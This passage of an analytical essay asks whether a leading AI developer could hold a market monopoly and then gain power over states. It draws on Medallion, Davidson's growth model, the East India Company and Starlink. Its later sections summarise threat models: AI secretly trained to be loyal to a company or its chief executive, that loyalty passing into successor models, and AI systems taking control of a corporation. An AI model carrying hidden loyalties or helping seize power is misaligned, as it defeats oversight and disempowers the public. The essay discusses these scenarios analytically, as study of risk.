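| Use of the model | What the firm earns | What rivals learn | What else the firm needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to everyone | A fee for every use, as far as its chips allow | How good the model is, plus answers they can train on | Chips to serve millions of users, sales and support staff |
| Sell to chosen customers | Higher fees from fewer buyers | Roughly what the model can do, and more if a customer leaks | Vetting and close ties with large buyers |
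| Sell finished products | The price of a drug, design or program | What the product is, but seldom how the model made it | Expertise, testing and partners in each industry |
| Use it only in-house | The whole profit of the businesses it enters | Little, until its success attracts attention | Nearly everything an ordinary competitor in those industries has |

Selling to everyone usually brings in money soonest, because customers find the valuable uses themselves. A firm can collect fees for one model from banks, hospitals and game studios without knowing much about any of them.

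Selling to a few customers makes sense when they value being the only ones with the model. A bank might pay $50 million a year for a trading model that no other bank can buy, but only $5 million for one that every bank has. If 20 banks want it, the firm earns $100 million by selling to all of them and $50 million by selling to one. Exclusivity therefore pays best where there are few large buyers.

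A firm that sells finished products can hide its model better than one that sells access to it. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, designs drug molecules with AI and keeps its best systems for its own work. In January 2024 the drug maker Eli Lilly agreed to pay it $45 million upfront and up to $1.7 billion more if the molecules met certain targets. Lilly already had the laboratories, factories and sales force that turn a molecule into a medicine. Isomorphic would have to build or buy those complementary assets to keep all the profit.

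A firm can also do both, selling one model while its staff use a better one. Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are already debating whether to keep future frontier models entirely for internal use.

### Why sellers keep little of the value

A buyer compares the best model with the next best, so the leader can charge more than its rival only by the difference in value between them. Suppose the leader's model is worth $10 to a customer on some task, a rival's is worth $9, and each costs $1 to run. Competition can push the rival's price down to $1, which would leave the customer $8 better off. The leader has to offer an equally good deal, so it can charge at most $2 and make $1 in profit. If the rival's model were worth only $4, the leader could charge $7.

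When rival products are equally good, price competition pushes the price down to the cost of serving one more customer, which economists call Bertrand competition. *Neural Network Effects*, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's summary of Korinek and Vipra's work, compares the AI market of October 2024 to this kind of market. Some observers thought then that the leading developers were barely covering their running costs. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating output by 92% since GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

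Innovators in other industries have also kept little of the value they created. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus used data on productivity, prices and profits to estimate that innovators in the US business sector kept about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations from 1948 to 2001. The share is small because innovators captured only about 7% of the gain at first, and competition then eroded their extra profit by about 20% a year.

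For example, suppose an innovation permanently saves society $1 billion a year. Its owner makes a profit of $70 million in the first year, and that profit then shrinks by 20% a year. With a discount rate of 10%, the savings are worth about $10 billion today and the owner's profit is worth about $230 million, or 2.3% of that.

Nordhaus's figure is an average over a whole economy, and it includes many small improvements that anyone could copy. A firm with a large private lead might keep far more than 2%. Even 2% would be $100 billion a year if AI added $5 trillion a year to world output.

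The erosion seems to be much faster in AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study which found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, its GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for 0.04 cents a question.

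The cost of a capability falls fastest when it is new, by 66% a quarter. Two years later, it falls at about half that rate. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition and better technology bring the price down. If a firm had to cut its price by 66% every quarter and its sales volume stayed the same, it would earn two-thirds of its total revenue from the capability in the first three months. In practice it would sell more as the price fell, so that share would be smaller.

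Estimates of how fast the price is falling vary a lot with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold fall each year, and cites earlier work by Erol and colleagues that found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics test and only a 3.2-fold fall on another. These figures are all for test questions. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objects that the cost of finished work also includes failed attempts, checking and a person's approval, and has probably fallen much more slowly. Another reader points out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so some of the fall may be due to subsidy.

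Falling costs do not necessarily hurt the leading firms. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that open models are a smaller threat than they appear, because frontier developers' models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. The o3 example supports this view, since both models belong to OpenAI. But a firm gains from lower costs only to the extent that it can keep the savings, and for most tasks customers have several other suppliers.

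Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 give an idea of how much a leading seller keeps. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Price cuts on new models and negotiated discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had.

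Price competition therefore explains only part of the loss. Without the $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. That is a thin margin for a company whose public model ranked first. Microsoft's operating margin is about 45%. But Anthropic's costs also include developing future models, so it may earn much more on each sale than its overall margin suggests.

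### What it costs to keep the model

A firm that stops selling its best model still has to pay for the next one. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year. At the end of September the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. With no revenue, that would last a little over two years if spending stayed flat, or just over one year if compute spending kept quadrupling annually. Investors might supply more, but they would want to know what they were paying for, so the firm would have to tell them something about its secret.

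A firm that keeps its model for internal use also has fewer chips for serving customers. The lost revenue is easy to overlook because the firm doesn't bill itself at list price. OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has been rising fast, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. While chips are scarce, OpenAI could be selling much of that computation to customers instead.

Suppose one H100-equivalent costs a firm $20,000 to use for a year, and customers would pay $35,000 for that year's work. The firm could instead use it to develop its own product, spending another $10,000 on staff and testing. The product has a 60% chance of earning $90,000 in three years and otherwise earns nothing, so its expected income is $54,000. If the firm needs a return of 15% a year, that income is worth about $35,500 today (54,000 ÷ 1.15³).

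| | Sold to customers | Own product, income this year | Own product, income in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected income, in today's money | $35,000 | $54,000 | $35,500 |
| Compute | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Staff and testing | – | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit | $15,000 | $24,000 | $5,500 |

On these numbers, the firm should develop its own product if the money arrives within about 16 months, and sell the compute otherwise. If it could get as many chips as it wanted, it would do both, because even the slow product makes a profit. A chip shortage therefore favours selling, unless the firm has very profitable uses of its own. Price competition makes selling less attractive. If the price to customers halved to $17,500, selling would lose $2,500 and the slow product would be the better use of the chip. But rivals with equally good models might develop the same product, and its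 price would then fall too.

The delay matters because many valuable products need slow steps outside the computer. If a new drug takes three years to discover and seven more for trials and approval, an AI that made discovery ten times faster would cut the total from 10 years to 7.3. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects physical research and development to advance proportionally less than digital work by 2030 for similar reasons, but notes that people will have strong incentives to speed up the slow steps. Other industries face similar delays because they have to wait for factories and building permits.

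Slow industries sometimes protect a newcomer better once it has entered. A drug patent lasts 20 years from filing. A firm only four months ahead in AI could use that time to find and patent a set of promising molecules, which would keep rivals from using them for years after they had caught up in AI. Patents can't give the same protection in most software or financial trading, where an in-house model would earn money soonest.

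### Thirty years of secret trading

The Medallion fund is probably the best example of a firm keeping a technical lead for its own use. Jim Simons, a mathematician and former US government code breaker, founded Renaissance Technologies in 1982, and the firm launched Medallion in 1988. The fund's computers search public financial data for small statistical patterns and trade on them.

According to the journalist Gregory Zuckerman, whose 2019 book on Simons is the main source for the fund's record, Medallion earned an average of 66% a year before fees. It never had a losing year before fees from 1988 to 2018. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* covers an analysis of those figures by the finance professor Bradford Cornell, who called the fund a possible "ultimate counterexample" to the theory that other traders should find any predictable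 pattern and compete the profit away.

Renaissance gave similar figures to the US government when it asked to let employees put retirement savings into the fund. The Department of Labor's *Proposed Exemptions From Certain Prohibited Transaction Restrictions* (2012) lists an average return of 76.91% before fees over 20 years. After fees, which included 5% of assets each year and 20% to 44% of profits, investors had averaged more than 40% a year since 1998.

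Secrecy only partly explains Medallion's returns. 7 Circles' *Renaissance* quotes Zuckerman's view that people overlook how much cheap borrowing contributed, along with talent, better data and a willingness to limit the fund's size. Medallion's positions in shares were generally four to five times its investors' capital. At 4.5 times, a 66% return on capital requires a return of only about 15% on the positions, before the cost of borrowing. Renaissance could borrow this heavily because its modest edge almost never failed.

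Renaissance also increased what its owners kept by treating many short-term trading profits as long-term gains, which are taxed at a lower rate. In 2021 its executives and investors agreed to pay billions of dollars to settle with the tax authorities. Senate investigators had earlier estimated the possible unpaid tax at $6.8 billion, as Bloomberg reported.

### How Renaissance kept its methods

Simons refused to explain how Medallion made its money, and his obituary in Fortune (2024) notes that competitors spent more than three decades trying to match it. They had little evidence to work from. Nobody outside Renaissance can query Medallion's system the way a rival can query an AI model that is on sale, and the fund's trades appear in the market mixed with everyone else's.

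Renaissance also made it expensive to leave. In 2011 it had about 275 employees, of whom 249 invested in its funds and about 100 owned part of the firm. The firm limited how much each employee could put into Medallion, and all but seven people, three of them founders, lost the right to invest if they left. An employee with $5 million in the fund would make $2 million a year at a 40% return. The same money would make $400,000 at 8% elsewhere, so leaving would cost that person $1.6 million a year, not counting any change in salary.

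Staff also sign confidentiality agreements, and Renaissance has sued to protect its methods. It accused two former employees and their new employer, the hedge fund Millennium Partners, of building a trading system from its secret algorithms. *Renaissance Technologies Corp. Settles Trade Secrets Dispute* (2009), published by Cravath, the law firm that represented Renaissance, reports that Millennium paid $20 million in 2007 and fired the two employees.

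Another trading firm, Jane Street, sued Millennium in a similar case in 2024 after two of its traders moved there. Jane Street said its profits from a secret strategy halved in March of that year because a competitor had begun using it. The traders denied taking any secrets and said they had never signed non-compete agreements, according to BNN Bloomberg. A hearing in the case revealed that the strategy involved options in India, so the lawsuit exposed part of the secret to other competitors.

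An AI developer would find Renaissance's methods hard to copy. Its researchers mostly work in California, where non-competes are void, and they change employers often. It also has thousands of staff, while Renaissance has a few hundred. It could offer staff a share of the profit from an in-house business, but that would keep them only if the business were already extremely profitable.

The largest difference between Medallion and an AI developer is the need for outside capital. Medallion needed so little that Renaissance could close it to new outside investors in 1993 and remove the remaining ones by 2005. In April 2011, outsiders held 0.13% of the $10.2 billion in the fund. At present, a developer can train a frontier model without outside capital only if it belongs to a company with large profits from another business. Google and Meta have such profits, which makes them better placed than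 Anthropic or OpenAI to keep a model off the market for years.

### Why Medallion stayed small

Renaissance limits Medallion to about $10 billion and pays out profits to keep it there. Without a limit, $10 billion growing at 66% a year would become $1.6 trillion in ten years and about $250 trillion in twenty, more than the value of all the shares in the world. No fund could sustain that growth, because its own trades would use up the opportunities it was trading on.

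Suppose Medallion's computers predict that a $100 share will soon rise by 10 cents. The fund's own buying pushes up the price, so the average price it pays rises by one cent for every 10,000 shares it buys.

| Shares bought | Profit per share | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9 cents | $900 |
| 50,000 | 5 cents | $2,500 |
| 80,000 | 2 cents | $1,600 |
| 100,000 | 0 cents | $0 |

Past 50,000 shares, every additional purchase reduces the total. The fund therefore makes many small trades. According to testimony on the Tax Policy Center site, the Renaissance funds made more than 100,000 trades a day, or over 30 million a year. A profit of 66% on $10 billion is $6.6 billion, which averages about $220 a trade.

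Renaissance earned more from its skills by selling outsiders a different product. In 2011 it managed $5.8 billion in funds that held mainly clients' money and used other strategies, which could absorb more money than Medallion's. These funds have done far worse than Medallion, which reportedly gained 76% in 2020 while the largest of them lost about a fifth. An AI firm that sold a weaker model and kept its best one for itself would be doing much the same.

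Medallion's lead brought high returns and made a few hundred people very rich, but the fund never came close to dominating finance. Other quantitative funds grew large during the same decades, and most investors never noticed any effect on share prices.

### Whether AI has a similar ceiling

An AI used only for trading would hit the same limit, and most other businesses have limits of their own. A firm that used its model to write accounting software could take customers from existing suppliers, but after that it would have to cut its price to sell more. Medallion could not use its skill at predicting share prices to design drugs or run a law firm, but a sufficiently capable AI might be able to apply its skills that widely.

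World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. To earn 1% of that, a firm making a profit of $6.6 billion a year in each market would need to succeed in about 180 markets. That sounds impossible for a company that needs experienced managers in each one, but it would be less implausible for a company whose AI could do most of the managers' work.

Stewart reports Epoch AI's upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. A firm with a tenth of the world's compute could then run close to 200 million of them, more than a hundred times Amazon's workforce. But a private lead lies in the firm's best model, which costs far more to run, so the firm could run far fewer of the agents that are better than everyone else's.

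It isn't clear that these agents could run a business without people. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The unreleased models at both companies may do better, but nobody outside those companies has tested them this way.

A developer that entered many markets would also lose customers. A law firm will hesitate to send its documents to a developer that has just opened a legal practice, especially if a rival's model is nearly as good. The developer would be trading the fees from every law firm that left for whatever its own practice could earn. If its model were far better than the rest, customers would find it harder to leave, but they could also fear, with some reason, that the developer would soon stop selling to them.

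The ceiling for AI is therefore likely to be much higher than Medallion's and to have different causes. Markets for digital work could fill up one after another as the firm entered them, and the need for chips, licences, factories and trust would limit how quickly it could enter new ones, giving rivals time to catch up. A firm that needs ten years to enter a hundred industries can't do it on a four-month lead unless it keeps renewing that lead.

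### Whether the first firm far ahead would keep a monopoly

*The AGI Windfall Mirage* (Graylin, 2026) argues that a private technical lead would not give one firm corporate dominance. Graylin, a technology executive who now researches the economics of AI at Stanford, believes many AI executives and investors expect the first company to reach human-level general AI to collect roughly what the world pays in wages for office work, about $30 trillion a year. He expects most of the gain to go to the companies that use AI, and eventually to their customers through lower prices. He adds that Chinese developers can train models at a tenth of the American cost and still make a profit after giving them away.

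His best evidence comes from interviews about 51 successful uses of AI in business. Companies that let AI agents work alone and refer only difficult cases to people had a median productivity gain of 71%, compared with 30% where people had to approve the AI's work. Results differed because of how companies organised themselves rather than which model they used. That supports his claim that customers bring much of what makes AI valuable. However, these companies could all buy models of roughly similar quality, so the interviews are weak evidence about a market in which one firm's model is far better than the others.

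Graylin also compares AI developers to Cisco, which made equipment for the early internet. Cisco's shares lost 86% of their value after March 2000 and didn't recover until December 2025, even though the company had been right about the internet. The comparison is more a warning to investors than evidence about monopoly, because Cisco's sales kept growing and its profits recovered. The fall mostly reflects how much people had overpaid for the shares. Graylin also expected Anthropic's rapid growth to slow. It has, but sales in the following quarter were running at $68 billion a year, up from the $44 billion he cited in May.

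Epoch AI makes a narrower case against monopoly. The best open models that run on a home computer's graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, so a firm would struggle to keep an advantage based on a fixed level of capability.

A firm that stayed four months ahead could keep offering the newest capability instead. If prices fell at the rate Epoch AI found for new capabilities, a customer who waited four months would pay about a quarter of the original price. Many would wait, but a trading firm whose competitors had already bought the model could not, and neither could a company defending its network against attackers who had the model. The leader could keep charging such customers a high price for years, even though each capability soon became cheap. It would also have the advantages that INET lists, such as customers' reluctance to change systems and AI that helps build its own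 successor.

This sort of monopoly would cover the newest work and leave the rest of the market competitive. To extend it across most of the economy, the leader would need a gap so wide that older models were no substitute even for ordinary tasks. Public models from different firms are nowhere near that far apart. The leader would also have to pay for the compute that kept it ahead. Renaissance could fund its work for decades with its own money, and it needed only a few hundred people. A developer spending $10 billion a quarter on compute probably has to sell something close to its best model, which its rivals can also buy.

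## From market dominance to power over states, and the precedents of the East India Company and Starlink

The fifth premise also requires a firm to turn its hold on customers into wider power. Wealth alone doesn't give a firm that power. Apple takes in more money than many governments, but it pays taxes and obeys court orders.

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours even when others resist. They call a concentration of power extreme only if AI helps a few people acquire it, those people use it to disempower most others, and nobody can later undo the result. A firm could get its way against a government for years and still fall far short of this definition.

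There are two arguments for how a technical lead could give a firm power on this scale. The first is that governments could come to depend on the firm's AI, and the second is that the firm or its home country could outgrow everyone else.

### Needing a firm's AI for protection against it

On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's analysis of pre-training loss, makes a four-premise argument based on dependence.

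1. People will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI.
2. Once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months becomes a huge gap in capability.
3. Nothing else can then defend against the leader's AI, so governments and armies have to rely on the leader.
4. A firm in that position holds power that nobody else can check.

Cotra supports the first premise by comparing AI to cars, which the police need because criminals have them. This is already true in software security, where AI finds flaws in important programs so fast that developers need AI to patch them in time. She expects the same in auditing, where AI could commit fraud too fast and subtle for people to catch, and eventually in policing and war.

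Needing AI is different from needing the best AI. The police can catch a faster car because they have radios and more cars. Similarly, people who defend software can read their own source code, which attackers often can't, and can shut off parts of a network. If an older model can find the same flaw at ten times the cost, a defender who is slightly behind mainly has to spend more money. But if the gap is wide enough, the older model might never find the flaw, however much the defender spends.

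The gap in capability depends on the second premise, since the same lead in time produces a larger gap when progress is faster. At the doubled pace Davidson estimated, a three-month lead equals six months of progress at the old rate. If the pace rose 16-fold, the same lead would equal four years of progress at the old rate, about as long as ChatGPT has been on the market. Nobody knows whether research will speed up that much. Cotra says only that there is "a good chance" the leader would end up with vastly more powerful AI than its competitors.

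The third premise is harder to combine with the second than it looks, because armies and government agencies usually take years to buy and test a new system. A firm that pulled ahead could not have a whole army running on its new model within a few months, and by then its rivals might have something similar. The argument works better if the army already uses the firm's older models and can switch to the new one with an update. Fear could also lead governments to buy and test systems faster.

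Project Glasswing was a minor case of such dependence. In April 2026 its participants could protect their software with a model about four months ahead of anything OpenAI sold. Anthropic decided who received that protection first, which gave it real power, but only for a few months. Stead and Hobbs distinguish between depending on AI because society cannot function without it and depending on it because the alternatives have disappeared. A country could depend on AI completely and still have five suppliers to choose from, so only the loss of alternatives would give one firm the position Cotra describes.

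Cotra imagines two ways for a firm to use that position. It could sell its AI to the government but train it to be loyal to the company or its chief executive, which she compares to having foreign double agents run the entire government. Or it could sell nothing and have its AI develop weapons that threaten the US military.

A model's hidden loyalty would be hard for outsiders to detect, especially if their own tools were much weaker. 80,000 Hours adds that such a model might pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to train. But hundreds of people now work on a frontier model, and many of them would have to take part or fail to notice. Secret weapons would need materials, factories and testing grounds, which take time to obtain and are hard to hide.

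In either case the firm starts as an ordinary company. The police can arrest its executives, and its data centres need electricity from outside. To get beyond the government's control, it has to get through a period in which the government can still act against it and has reason to. The legal remedies Cotra proposes would have to be in force before that period ended.

The third premise seems the weakest. It requires a gap so wide that several rival firms and a government could not protect themselves even by using the next-best AI together. If such a gap opened, the fourth premise would be easy to believe.

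### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought examines whether the country that leads in AI could come to make up almost the whole world economy, without needing weapons or hidden loyalties.

In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same rate, one that starts eight times as large stays eight times as large. Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do all kinds of work. A country could then spend its output on building more of them, which would produce more output, so growth would keep speeding up. He acknowledges most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

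He illustrates the idea with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y0 ÷ (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is the economy's starting size, t is the number of years, and the growth rate is k times the economy's current size. If k is 0.02, an economy of size 1 starts out growing by 2% a year, and an economy of size 0.5 by 1%.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 20 | 1.67 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
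| 40 | 5 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 49 | 50 | 0.98 | 51 |

The larger economy would become infinite in year 50, so the equation can describe only part of any real country's history. The smaller economy needs the same 50 years to reach size 1, where the larger one began, so it follows the same path 50 years late, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars. If growth eventually stopped at a physical limit, the smaller economy would catch up.

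Davidson thinks a leader could prevent that by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, such as those in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that produced 90% of world output and claimed 90% of the solar system could keep its share permanently, even after others had matched its technology. He doesn't know whether a country with 60% of output could claim much more than 60% of space.

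### Trade, self-sufficiency and copying

Davidson's objections all start from the equation's false assumption that each country is isolated. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded freely with one another, they would act as a single economy three times as large and outgrow the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

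Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States now produces about a quarter of world output, and if its output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be 200 ÷ (200 + 75), or about 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

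No country can make everything it needs, though. Without trade, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A country that had produced more than half of world output would still do so, and with growth that fast it might soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

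This reply depends heavily on everyone losing the same proportion. A country whose lead depends on AI needs chips more than most, so it might lose far more than a country that mainly grows food and makes machinery.

Davidson takes copying more seriously than the other objections. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology that richer countries had already developed. He argues that even OpenAI's published graph of how o1 improved with more computation made similar AI systems easier to build.

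Trade would spread the new technology further. Suppose American AI teaches workers in a German factory to build better robots. The factory, its workers and the robots are all in Germany, as is the next generation of robots that those robots build. If several American firms compete to advise the factory, its owners may keep most of the profit. To prevent this spread, the US government would have to stop American companies from making such sales, which would also reduce American output.

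Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He thinks the most likely version is a group of allies extending today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Members might worry that some of them would later do the same to the others, though he thinks a shared ideology could keep the group together.

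### One company against the world's machines

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether a single company could do the same. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which it might get by automating AI research before its rivals and then buying most of the world's AI chips. To keep the monopoly, it might lobby for favourable rules, fight competition cases in court or sabotage its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's mental labour, adjusted for quality.

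The company would also need machines, buildings and vehicles, because thinking alone doesn't produce goods. Davidson puts the world's stock of this physical capital at about $400 trillion. Even spending $1 trillion a year, the company couldn't buy more than half of that. It would have to build factories and robots that make more of themselves before a rival caught up in AI.

In his generous example, the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to $1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion, more than everyone else has. The table shows how much longer the company would need with slower machines, assuming the rest of the world's capital doesn't grow.

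| Time for the capital to double | Time to grow from $1 trillion to $400 trillion |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 8.6 months |
| 3 months | 2.2 years |
| 1 year | 8.6 years |

Davidson himself estimates that soon after AI reached human level, physical capital would double in about a year. At that speed, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later added that the relevant AI would already have rapidly improved its own software, so it would be far above human level and faster doubling would be more plausible. He still calls the outcome unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". A company is also easier to coordinate than a country, so it could more easily refuse the sales that help others catch up.

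Current revenues show how far AI firms are from dominating the world economy. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, was $81 billion as of October 31, 2026, according to a securities filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was $50 billion, according to Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects world output of about $126.3 trillion for the year.

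| | Annual figure | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | $50 billion | 0.04% |
| Anthropic's revenue | $81 billion | 0.06% |
| 1% of world output | $1.26 trillion | 1% |
| Half of world output | $63 trillion | 50% |

Anthropic would have to grow about 16-fold to reach 1% and 780-fold to reach half. These figures understate the growth needed, because output statistics count only the value a firm adds to what it buys, and Anthropic spends more than half of its revenue on computing that it mostly rents.

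However, Anthropic has grown very quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the two companies' combined run rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. It cites a reported $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July, so Anthropic's run rate rose by about 25% in the next three months. If it kept growing at that pace and world output stood still, Anthropic would reach 1% of world output in about three years and half of it in seven and a half. No company has grown that large, and Anthropic would need to stay ahead for years rather than months.

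### Nations, corporations and control from inside

In the discussion of Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 essay, he and Paul Christiano debated whether a technical lead could give a company power over states. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead in technology and easily win a war, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up. He did not think a corporation could plausibly do the same.

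Christiano's objection was economic. He argued that a firm that hoards its technology should fall behind firms that sell theirs and use the money to develop more. If AI depends on compute, a project with more compute than everyone else combined would already account for a large part of the world's spending. He thought such a project would be more like a coalition of states than a company.

Kokotajlo later replied that small entities often gain control of large ones. He had in mind a corporation that gained control of the US government through lobbying and activism, helped by advanced technology and perhaps some dishonesty, rather than one at war with the United States. He usually imagined that AI systems had already taken control of the corporation.

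The reply makes the firm's size matter much less. Organisations spend very roughly $4 billion a year on registered lobbying of the US federal government, about a twentieth of Anthropic's annualised revenue. Money alone seldom wins, because opponents lobby too and politicians face voters. But a firm with far better AI than its opponents might also have better arguments, better information about each politician and an answer to every objection within minutes.

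80,000 Hours describes a slower route to corporate power over governments, one that doesn't require a plot. Governments have an economic incentive to look after their citizens, since healthy and educated people produce more and pay more tax. If AI companies came to provide most of a government's revenue, that incentive would weaken, and officials would have more reason to please the companies.

In a later exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo also argued that a firm could pay for its own industrial base through trade. It would sell ordinary products made with its AI and spend the money on raw materials and labour to build robots and factories. These could build more robots and factories, and the firm would keep the best for itself. Once this private economy could grow without outside help, the firm would no longer need money from anyone.

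Davidson answered that suppliers would have bargaining power. ASML, for example, could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the second-place AI firm. Building chip machines without ASML would take many months even with superhuman AI, because ASML's factories contain years of its suppliers' output. Kokotajlo thought the leading AI firm could outbid ASML for those suppliers, or hire away ASML's staff.

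Kokotajlo and Davidson both gave more than a 5% chance to an extreme version in which superintelligent AI develops self-replicating machines in under three months, and Kokotajlo put the chance below 50%. They differed mostly about how long the firm's monopoly would last and whether the firm could avoid sharing its gains with the companies it needed. Christiano's objection is still strong against any slower version, because a firm that has to trade for years gives others years to copy it, tax it or take it over.

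### The East India Company

One corporation, the East India Company, came to rule a large country. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave its merchants a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Later charters allowed it to raise troops and wage war. For a century and a half it was mainly a trader, with coastal posts in India that depended on the goodwill of local rulers. When it fought the Mughal Empire in the 1680s, it lost and had to pay a fine.

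By the 1750s the Mughal empire had broken up into competing states. The Company was fighting its French counterpart and had begun training Indian soldiers in European drill. In 1756 the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal captured the Company's base at Calcutta. Robert Clive, a Company officer, retook it with the help of the Royal Navy, and in June 1757 he defeated the nawab at Plassey.

Clive's force of about 3,000 beat the nawab's army of perhaps 50,000 largely because most of the nawab's men never fought. Their commander, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to change sides in return for the throne, and Bengal's leading bankers supported the plot. Technology and training mattered more at Buxar in 1764, where the Company's infantry and field guns beat a much larger army that did fight.

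In August 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. About 20 million people lived there. Clive expected a surplus of about £1.65 million a year.

The Company used the taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more territory to tax. By the early nineteenth century its army had around 200,000 troops, nearly all of them Indian, and was larger than those of many European states. This feedback loop was much like those in RAND's model, with land in place of AI.

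The East India Company's technical lead faded long before its power did. The southern state of Mysore and the Maratha states in central and western India trained infantry in the European style and cast good cannon. Mysore also used war rockets, and it destroyed a Company force at Pollilur in 1780. But the Company could replace its losses because it had Bengal's taxes, loans from Indian bankers, and British regiments and warships when it needed them. As in the textile industry, a temporary technical lead had helped its owner acquire more durable assets, though the Company took many of them by force.

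The British state was slow to control the Company, partly because the state profited from it. In 1767 the Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year, and many members of Parliament owned its shares. A famine killed millions of people in Bengal in 1769 and 1770, while the Company went on collecting taxes. By 1772 the Company was close to bankruptcy and had to ask the government for a loan.

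Parliament imposed conditions on the East India Company through the Regulating Act of 1773, which created a governor-general and a supreme court in Bengal. From 1784, a government board supervised the Company's political decisions. Parliament ended most of the Company's trade monopoly in 1813 and its trading business in 1833. After the rebellion of 1857, it transferred the government of India to the Crown in 1858.

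Technology helped the Company win some important battles, but its power depended more on its charter, Britain's armed forces and the rivalries among Indian rulers. The Company also fits Kokotajlo's point about small entities, since it gained Bengal largely by allying with people inside the government it replaced. But Britain could always overrule the Company, because its directors lived in London and it needed Parliament to renew its charter. Ending Company rule took 85 years from the first serious law regulating it, and the main obstacles were political.

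An AI firm might similarly become very powerful in a weak or divided country that depended on it, while remaining subject to its home government.

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX's Starlink network provides internet access through thousands of satellites in low orbit. It became essential to Ukraine in February 2022, when Russia invaded and hackers disabled much of another satellite network that Ukraine's army used. Soldiers could set up a small Starlink terminal within minutes almost anywhere, and the network proved hard to jam.

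In September 2022, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, stopped a Ukrainian military operation by refusing to extend Starlink coverage. Ukraine wanted to attack Russia's fleet in Crimea with explosive boats guided through Starlink, which did not cover that area. Musk said that switching on coverage would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He later added that US sanctions prevented service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president, but no such order came.

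The US government was much more directly involved in the events of October 2026. By then Ukraine was using Starshield, a military version of Starlink, on its drones and vehicles. On the night of 13 October, without warning, new limits cut off terminals that moved too fast. Troops had to cancel combat missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*.

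According to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026), drones at first lost their connection above 160 kilometres an hour. The next day the limit fell to between 60 and 80, and a day later it rose again. A limit of 160 doesn't affect a lorry, but Russia's common long-range attack drones fly at about 185, so an interceptor that depends on the link can't catch them. Meduza notes that SpaceX had also imposed speed limits early in 2026, with the stated aim of stopping Russian units from guiding drones with Starlink. Speed limits could therefore help or hurt Ukraine, depending on whose terminals they covered.

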